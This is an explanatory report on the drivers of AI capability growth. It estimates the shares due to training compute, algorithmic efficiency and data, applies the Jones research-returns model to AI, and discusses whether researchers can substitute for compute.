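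High benchmark scores don't translate directly into useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability.

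These problems affect estimates of capability more clearly than estimates of its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones but improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks were much tidier than most jobs, so progress on real work could still be slower.

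### Inputs and capabilities side by side

Not all inputs to AI research sped up when capabilities did. The table compares their annual growth in earlier and later periods, which vary because the data cover different years.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | none (2022–2024) | 2.3 times (2025) |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | 6 times (2023) | 2.5 times (since 2024) |
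| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4 times (2024) | 4 times (2025) |
| Anthropic's staff | no comparable figure | 2.7 times (since the end of 2024) |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 1.29 times (2017–2022) | 1.31 times (2022–2025) |
| Best ECI score | 8 points (to April 2024) | 15 points (April 2024 to December 2025) |
| 50% time horizon | 3.4 times (2019 to early 2025) | 7 times (since 2023) |

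Growth in new computing capacity was fastest the year before the ECI sped up, while corporate investment took off the year after. This timing is weak evidence that chips drove the speedup. A chip delivered in 2023 might train a model released in 2024 or 2025, but if any delay is allowed, it is easy to match one change in capabilities to a change in some input. Almost everything in AI has grown since 2022, so nearly any two series will rise together, even if neither causes the other.

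Investment and capability advances drive each other. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips, as happened after ChatGPT. A new method can also increase both at once. Reasoning models improved test scores and gave companies a reason to buy more computing power, because they use more of it for each answer.

Better evidence comes from cases where only one input changes. Meta, for example, trained several sizes of its Llama models with the same methods and data, so the differences in their scores show the effect of extra training compute alone.

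## How much of the progress came from computing power, and how much from better methods?

Frontier developers have increased the compute used in their largest training runs about fivefold a year since 2020. Better methods and data have probably cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to ten each year. On those figures, training compute accounted for roughly 40–70% of the growth in effective compute. The split is uncertain because nobody can observe the improvement in methods directly. It is also partly artificial, because some of the most important methods help mainly in large training runs.

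### Measuring methods by subtraction

Researchers estimate how much the extra training compute alone would have improved the models, then credit the rest of the improvement to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure a country's productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

Suppose that within a family of models such as Llama, ten times the compute adds 10 points on a capability index, and that the best models gain 15 points in a year. With the old methods, that gain would have taken 10^1.5, or about 32 times the compute. If developers used only five times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of 6.3.

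The result depends heavily on the first step. If ten times the compute adds 15 points instead of 10, the same year's gain matches the effect of only a tenfold increase in compute, and the contribution of methods falls from 6.3 to 2. The remainder also includes everything the researcher couldn't measure, such as better data, training aimed at particular tests, and errors in estimating how much compute a developer used.

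### Training compute per model

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's mid-2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. More and better chips explain most of the growth, but developers also train for longer. Frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

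There is little data on models released since 2024, especially on post-training, which matters much more now that the best models are reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute after 2024 among the figures they would most like companies to publish.

This gap matters because the fivefold trend may not have held recently. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, methods and data must have produced most of that year's gains, and an estimate that assumed compute was still growing fivefold would attribute too much of the progress to compute.

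### Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and eight co-authors. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They collected results for 231 models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trained on:

error = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

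"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses a formula in which effective parameters and effective data grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the actual amounts stay the same. The growth rates that best fit the results measure the improvement in methods. After testing about 90 versions of the formula, the paper estimated that the compute needed for a given result had halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), close to a threefold gain each year. From 2014 to 2023, better methods contributed a factor of about 22,000 and training compute a factor of about a million. The data end before the first reasoning models, so the estimate is better suited to describing past progress than the current rate.

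Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, included gains from post-training and measured progress with METR's time horizon. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.454%. They could then work out the gain from methods:

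growth in algorithmic efficiency = (growth in time horizon ÷ 0.454) − growth in training compute

A time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows at a continuous rate of 1.22 a year. If the time horizon grows 0.454 times as fast as effective compute, then effective compute grew at a rate of 2.69, or almost 15-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5, which is the figure Whitfill and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, and two model families may not represent all models.

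Ho's best guess in February 2026 was much higher, at about tenfold a year for the whole training process. Ho based this judgement on several estimates rather than one calculation. One of them, by Ho and colleagues, used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave a gain of about sixfold a year.

The last column of the table shows the share of growth in effective compute that came from training compute, assuming training compute grew fivefold a year. The share is calculated from continuous growth rates, so for a threefold yearly gain in efficiency it is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10) = 59%.

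| Estimate | Measure of progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Range | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 59% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5 times | 1.9–37 | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6 times | 2–50 | 47% |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement from several studies | 10 times | 2–50 | 41% |

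The ranges are 95% intervals, except Ho's 2026 range, which is an 80% interval. The range for the 2024 paper is wider than the paper originally reported because it comes from a later calculation with updated data.

### Why the estimates differ

These estimates can all be defensible, partly because they cover different stages of training and different periods. If better pretraining methods triple efficiency each year and better post-training methods triple it again, the whole process improves ninefold a year. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at about threefold a year, but did not explain the estimate. Whitfill and colleagues' data go back to 2019, so their average includes several years before reasoning models. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on some benchmarks, which would greatly raise any average that covers only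 recent years.

Estimates also depend on whether researchers track the best models or the ones catching up with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But a developer that is catching up can use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, while a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the original.

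*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that better methods had their largest effects below the frontier. At the frontier, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Because their methods differed, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

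Estimating the rate of efficiency gains from only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. Even a tenfold annual gain is hard to believe over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts this because the two designs are so similar.

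The estimates could also be too high because developers choose how much compute and data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 paper assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods use less data because they can get by with less, the analysis will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the contribution of methods. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper estimated it at about 0.04.

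Taken at face value, that difference means the 2024 paper overstated the growth rate of efficiency about ninefold, and the true gain is about 13% a year instead of threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the bias could be in the opposite direction if the developers with the best methods also use the most data. Ho takes the criticism seriously but still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different approaches all give fast rates. Most of those approaches rely on data about released models and share this problem, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring.

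### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose each model's methods and compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one part of the method at a time, and measured how much less compute the model needed to reach the same error.

Most changes made training less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested:

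- a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text
- about a threefold gain from better data
- about a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into pieces

That brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper.

To see whether larger models gained more, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results:

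error above the unavoidable minimum = constant × compute^(−exponent)

Error fell faster with added compute for a modern Transformer (exponent 0.093) than for an LSTM (0.067). The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067 = 1.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. An older Transformer, without most of the improvements made since 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so those improvements must have helped small and large models about equally.

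Changing how they divided compute between model size and data also helped developers more in larger training runs. Under the "Kaplan" rule of 2020, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, both would grow about tenfold. The older rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The total gain since 2012 came to 3,360-fold:

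| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, while the 76-fold gain for small models is equivalent to only about 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote the same figure for small models but a somewhat higher one, 2.5-fold, for the frontier.

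The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiments were very small. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Lowering or raising the difference between the exponents by 25% changes the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The study also leaves out post-training and everything developers have learned since 2023. The finding that Transformers benefit more from scale is much firmer than the estimate of the total gain.

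Because some gains depend on scale, measured progress also depends on which older design researchers use for comparison. Suppose developers kept the same mixture-of-experts Transformer for years and only increased their compute. Their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the designs widens with scale. A comparison with an ordinary Transformer would show no progress, because the gain would stay at twofold.

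### What if compute stopped growing?

If new methods pay off only with more compute, a halt in compute growth would also slow the gains from methods. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller) × training compute

With training compute fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limited compute could also slow the discovery of better methods, because a method that works well only at large scale may look useless in a small trial.

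However, researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers had little reason to look for methods that made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, developers could start looking for such methods, and some academic groups already work on smaller runs. Past data can't show how well this would work, because frontier developers haven't faced a long halt in compute growth.

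Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since developers would otherwise have found them already. One encouraging case is DeepSeek-V3, which was the best open pretrained model at its release and used a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3, the next best. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) highlights three changes to the Transformer design that helped. This shows that a developer can still save a lot of compute within a familiar design, but not that developers would find such savings every year.

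### Data as a third source of progress

Most efficiency estimates count better data as better methods, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats data as a separate driver of progress, alongside compute and algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's much weaker Llama 2, which has almost the same design and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

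In 2025, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training method and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

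The gains from better data and better methods overlap, so they shouldn't be multiplied. Their product would be 44-fold over the six years, but using the newest data and methods together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Patel and Han also caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from more material of mixed quality. Many improvements in methods make large training runs possible by keeping them stable or saving memory, a benefit that experiments with small models can't show.

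The disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two studies measure different outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text. Training on thousands of mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's results on a mathematics benchmark but barely improve its text prediction. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to a discussion of Millidge's essay, stressed that their results don't show how much data contributed to capabilities more broadly. Design changes such as the Transformer may therefore explain much of the progress in predicting text, while data may explain more of the recent progress on benchmarks.

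Developers spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply examples written or checked by people, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Some are near-exact copies of websites such as Amazon or Airbnb, and others reproduce a programmer's computer. Ho puts data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including these environments, in the billions of dollars.

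Some of the measured gain in efficiency therefore came from spending on data. Paying a thousand doctors to write medical questions makes a model better at medicine, and an estimate that leaves out this spending will attribute the improvement to better algorithms. Millidge thinks data spending could plausibly be growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but has too little evidence to be confident. If data spending stopped growing, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress could slow too.

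Some data improvements are also hard to repeat. Once a developer has filtered the poor pages out of its web data, filtering again helps much less. Data for post-training may be easier to expand, because companies can keep buying new practice tasks. Patel and Han didn't test these tasks or synthetic data, although both are now central to how frontier companies train models.

### Adding researchers without adding compute

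Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If training compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still triple each year, which is 41% of the old growth rate on a log scale. If the only gains left were as slow as those Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, about 1.5-fold a year, growth would fall to 15% of the old rate. With Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, growth would continue at 59% of its earlier rate after training compute stopped growing.

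To keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year, extra researchers would have to make efficiency grow about 2.5 times as fast if it now grows threefold a year, and almost seven times as fast if it now grows 1.5-fold. Hiring more people would help most with work that doesn't need a larger training run, such as finding errors in data or designing better practice tasks. Even then, researchers need compute to test whether a change works, and experiments already took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

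## How does more research effort turn into faster progress?

In the standard economic model of research, steady growth in research effort produces steady progress, and only faster growth in effort permanently raises the rate of progress. The size of the effect depends on the return to research, which is the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates for AI are close to 1, so if effort tripled every year, efficiency would also triple every year. The data are poor, though, and the true return could plausibly be half or twice that.

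### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Earlier theories had implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones noted that the number of researchers in the United States had risen enormously, while productivity growth had stayed about the same or fallen. Applied to AI, the model is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, in units chosen so that the equation needs no constant. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast efficiency is rising at a given moment.

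The exponent λ describes how the pace of improvement changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, a field needs four times the effort to improve twice as fast.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

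growth rate of efficiency = R^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β is 1 and a team is improving efficiency by 10% a year. Once efficiency has doubled, the same team will improve it by only 5% a year. If β were 0, past progress would not slow later progress, and a team of constant size could keep improving efficiency by 10% a year forever.

To find the long-run pace, take the logarithm of the growth rate and see how it changes over time. Writing g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of effort,

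yearly change in ln(g_A) = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Growth in effort pushes the pace up, and accumulated progress pushes it down. The pace is constant when the two cancel out:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If efficiency is growing faster than this formula gives, the second term outweighs the first and growth slows until the two terms balance. The result doesn't depend on the amount of effort, so if two fields have the same exponents, the one with ten times the effort will be further ahead but won't advance any faster unless its effort is also growing faster.

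### Three cases

For example, if λ and β both equal 1, the model simplifies to dA/dt = R, so efficiency at any time is its starting value plus all the effort since. These exponents are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either one well for AI. If effort triples every year and efficiency starts at 1, effort has to start at ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the field to be on its long-run path.

In the first case, research effort keeps tripling each year, and efficiency also triples each year. In the second, effort doubles overnight, perhaps because of one very large investment, and then goes back to tripling each year. In the third, effort stops growing. The table shows the level of efficiency in each case.

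| | Formula | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps tripling | 3^t | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| One extra doubling | 2 × 3^t − 1 | 5 | 17 | 53 |
| Effort stops growing | 1 + 1.10t | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The extra doubling of investment speeds up progress only temporarily. Efficiency rises fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third, close to the normal threefold. It approaches twice the level it would otherwise have reached. At the normal rate, efficiency doubles in about 7.6 months, so the field ends up permanently about that far ahead of where it would have been.

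That lead doesn't depend on λ or β, which only affect how soon it arrives. The field has reached each level of effort 7.6 months early, so in the long run it also reaches each level of efficiency 7.6 months early.

If effort stops growing, efficiency still rises by the same amount each year, but that amount is a shrinking share of the total. The continuous growth rate after t years is 1.10 / (1 + 1.10t), which starts at a pace of threefold a year. Efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. After three years, it is less than a sixth of what it would have been if the threefold pace had continued.

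Once effort stops growing, the growth rate takes 1/(λ × g_R) years to halve. If λ = 1 and effort had been tripling every year, halving takes about eleven months. A lower λ makes the slowdown more gradual. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, for a return of 1.25, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. With those values, efficiency would grow about fourfold a year while effort kept tripling. If effort then stopped growing, efficiency growth would slow to 2.6-fold a year after one year, 2.1-fold after two and 1.8-fold after three, and the growth rate would take 2.3 years to halve.

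The return alone therefore isn't enough to predict how a funding freeze would affect progress in its first few years, because two fields with the same return can slow down at very different speeds, depending on how much their researchers had been duplicating each other's work.

### When investors notice AI

Tom Davidson used this kind of model in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of rapid AI progress. In Davidson's framework, investment grows at a moderate rate until investors notice what AI can do, then jumps.

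A one-off increase in research effort puts the field further ahead than it would have been, but doesn't make progress permanently faster. If investors instead make effort grow faster every year, progress speeds up for as long as they keep doing so.

Even then, the acceleration takes time. Suppose λ and β are 1 and effort has been doubling every year, so efficiency has too. If effort then starts to triple every year, efficiency rises 2.3-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.9-fold in the third, approaching threefold. Someone who checked after the first year would see only slightly faster progress despite much faster growth in effort, and might wrongly conclude that the extra investment was wasted.

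The years since 2022 look broadly like Davidson's scenario, but they are a poor test of it. New AI computing capacity surged in 2023, while corporate investment didn't take off until 2025, so it is unclear when the jump happened. No frontier company has published a data series on its real research effort that starts before ChatGPT's release.

### How to measure the return

On a steady path, the return to research effort is g_A, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, divided by g_R, the growth rate of research input. Estimates of g_A from studies of algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Estimating g_R requires combining researchers and computing power into one quantity, which can be done in two ways.

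The first starts from total R&D spending and removes price changes:

growth in effort = growth in spending − growth in input prices

The second averages the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending:

growth in effort = (compute share × growth in compute) + (staff share × growth in staff)

The weights make sense if companies spend their money efficiently. Such a company would move money from salaries to chips as long as that produced more research, stopping when the last dollar spent on each produced the same amount. At that point, if compute is two-thirds of the budget, 1% more compute raises total effort by about 0.67%. With accurate data, the two methods give the same answer.

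The choice of price index matters a lot for AI because compute gets cheaper while researchers get more expensive. Suppose a company's R&D spending triples in a year, with two-thirds going to compute, whose price falls 20%, and one-third to staff, whose pay rises 30%. The price changes nearly cancel out, and real effort grows 3.2-fold. Adjusting the whole budget for pay alone would put that growth at only 2.3-fold. If efficiency also triples, the estimated return to research effort is 0.95 using the first figure and 1.31 using the second. No existing price index suits AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to build and publish their own.

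Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the second method to OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, and they put compute's share of the cost at 0.67. Effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, or about 3.2-fold a year. They took efficiency growth to be 1.1, close to threefold a year. Dividing this by effort growth gives a return of about 0.96.

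However, their compute figure measures spending, not the amount of computing. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and correcting for this would lower the return to about 0.83. Their uncertainty about compute's share of the cost matters much less, since the return only moves between 0.99 and 0.93 across their whole range of shares, from 0.59 to 0.75.

Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler estimate in September 2026. They assumed that staff and experimental compute each triple every year, so research effort also triples, regardless of each input's share of costs. With efficiency also tripling each year, the return to research effort is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

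This tidy result doesn't warrant much confidence. The figure for experimental compute is the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, while OpenAI's own capacity grew about fourfold a year. The staff figure counts all employees, although recent job advertisements suggest that research staff grow more slowly than the rest. The calculation also omits growth in the computing used to run AI systems as researchers, because no company has disclosed what share of R&D spending goes to it.

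These errors partly offset each other, and all are small compared with the uncertainty about efficiency. If effort triples each year, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency implies a return of 2.1, and a 1.5-fold gain implies 0.37.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort also gives the correct return only when progress is steady. In the case where effort stops growing, efficiency still rises 2.1-fold in the first year, so the division would give an infinite return, even though the true value is 1.

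### Returns in other industries

Most evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in several industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

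They measured effort by dividing R&D spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if the company spent some of it on equipment. They assumed λ is 1, partly because less talented researchers earn less and so already count for less in the spending figures.

Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper reports β for each case, and the return is 1/β when λ = 1. For transistors, β is 0.2, so the return is 5. For corn yields, β is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research counts, so the return is 0.14 to 0.22. Progress per researcher fell in every industry they studied, except on one of two measures for cotton.

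For the US economy as a whole, the published version of the paper estimates β at about 3.1, which implies a return of 0.32. The return for AI is near 1, between those for the whole economy and transistors. This comparison is loose because each case measures something different, and doubling the transistors on a chip isn't the same kind of achievement as doubling national productivity.

Progress per researcher fell 6.8% a year in semiconductors but only about 5% a year in the whole economy, even though β was far lower in semiconductors. This happened because chip companies expanded their research much faster. Rapid growth in research effort lowers progress per researcher quickly, even in a field where ideas are getting harder to find only slowly.

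Progress per unit of research effort should fall very fast in AI. If effort triples each year and the pace of progress stays constant, it falls by two-thirds every year. Bloom and colleagues call the need for ever more research to keep the same pace the "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

A freeze in research effort would also slow progress much sooner in AI than in other fields. US research effort has grown about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If it stopped growing and λ were 1, productivity growth would take about 23 years to halve, compared with eleven months for AI.

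### Does rising spending show that progress is slowing?

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that AI research already has clearly diminishing returns. El Louadi's chart compares yearly R&D spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Spending rises from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

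The argument fails mainly because MMLU scores were close to the maximum by 2025. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 66% would raise a score of 92% to only about 96%. Constant progress could therefore have produced nearly all of the decline that El Louadi reports.

The spending figures are also a poor measure of research effort. They come from PitchBook, CB Insights and McKinsey, and the first two mainly track investors' deals rather than research budgets.

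Better data still wouldn't support El Louadi's conclusion, because "diminishing returns" can mean either that each improvement takes more effort than the last or that progress is slowing. In the Jones model, any β above 0 implies the first, but progress can still hold steady or even accelerate if effort grows fast enough. To show that progress was slowing, El Louadi would need a measure that hadn't saturated, and the ECI rose faster after 2024 than before.

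El Louadi makes a related but stronger claim that, through 2025, AI systems were not yet improving themselves with little outside help. If they had been, developers should have needed less additional money and computing for each advance, but they needed more.

### Returns in software

Other kinds of software may be a closer comparison for AI than corn or the whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the returns to research effort in five areas. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, except for chess, where the range is the estimate plus or minus one standard error.

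| | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.68–0.98 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change in thousands of games. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day, and converted 255 measurements of playing strength into gains in efficiency. Tests grew 23% a year and efficiency grew 55%, so dividing the growth rates gives a return of 2.4. Fitting the full model gives 0.83, about a third as much. The fitted λ was only 0.39, and when λ is low, efficiency growth adjusts slowly to effort growth. Cunningham and colleagues also divided growth rates to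 get a return of 1 for AI, so an error of this size is possible in their estimate too.

For the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each, and they measured research effort by the number of published authors. One data point can't determine two exponents, so the results depend partly on their prior assumptions. The wide intervals account for some of this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

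They also rechecked the figures for the US economy. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 66 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations, so they couldn't rule out that effort had no effect on productivity. Two smooth upward trends are weak evidence that one causes the other, even if research does raise productivity, and AI has far fewer years of data.

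Eth and Davidson (2025) read this evidence more optimistically. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they conclude that returns in software may be high enough for AI systems that do research to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Weaknesses in the data

Ho and Whitfill doubt that anyone can settle the question with existing data. They estimated returns to language-model research by counting papers on language processing, and got a central estimate above 1. But the count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past parts of a network, an idea that came largely from computer vision research.

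Ho and Whitfill's estimate, based on OpenAI's compute and staff, leaves out what OpenAI learns from universities and rival companies. If outside research helps and grows more slowly than OpenAI's own, total effort has grown more slowly than the estimate assumes, so the true return to research effort is higher than estimated. Ho and Whitfill think the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, although methods from outside the big companies may be less useful if nobody has tested them on large models.

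Estimates of research returns for Moore's law depend heavily on how effort is defined. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. When they counted only the share of each firm's R&D that its patents linked to semiconductors, they estimated that progress per researcher had fallen 8-fold since 1971, which implies a return of about 7.3. When they counted only Intel and AMD, the estimated fall was 352-fold and the implied return about 2.6. AI researchers face a similar choice between counting the whole field and counting a few companies, and new companies nearly always grow faster than the field as a whole.

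To measure progress, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, but reasoning models may have sped up that improvement. If so, g_A divided by g_R no longer equals the return on research effort.

The model may also be unreliable when inputs grow as fast as they do in AI. Jones designed it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas AI companies increase their inputs severalfold in a year. It also sets no hard limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that a big enough increase in effort would produce almost any amount of progress overnight.

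### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

So far, research effort has been a single number, but the mix of researchers and compute matters too. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies respond by using σ% more compute per researcher. Values above 1 mean that the inputs are good substitutes. Values below 1 mean that they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the whole. A common formula is

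effort = (s × compute^ρ + (1 − s) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and s is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens to effort if a company hires ten times as many researchers but gets no more compute, with s set at two-thirds and both inputs starting at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Total effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0 | no change |

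At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise effort only 1.5-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute are very good substitutes.

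Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that a realistic test of a new method needs more compute as the best models get larger. It replaces the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

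The two versions conflict because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' pay. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that pay took a smaller share of their spending, as happens when two inputs are good substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which they would do only if researchers couldn't replace experiments.

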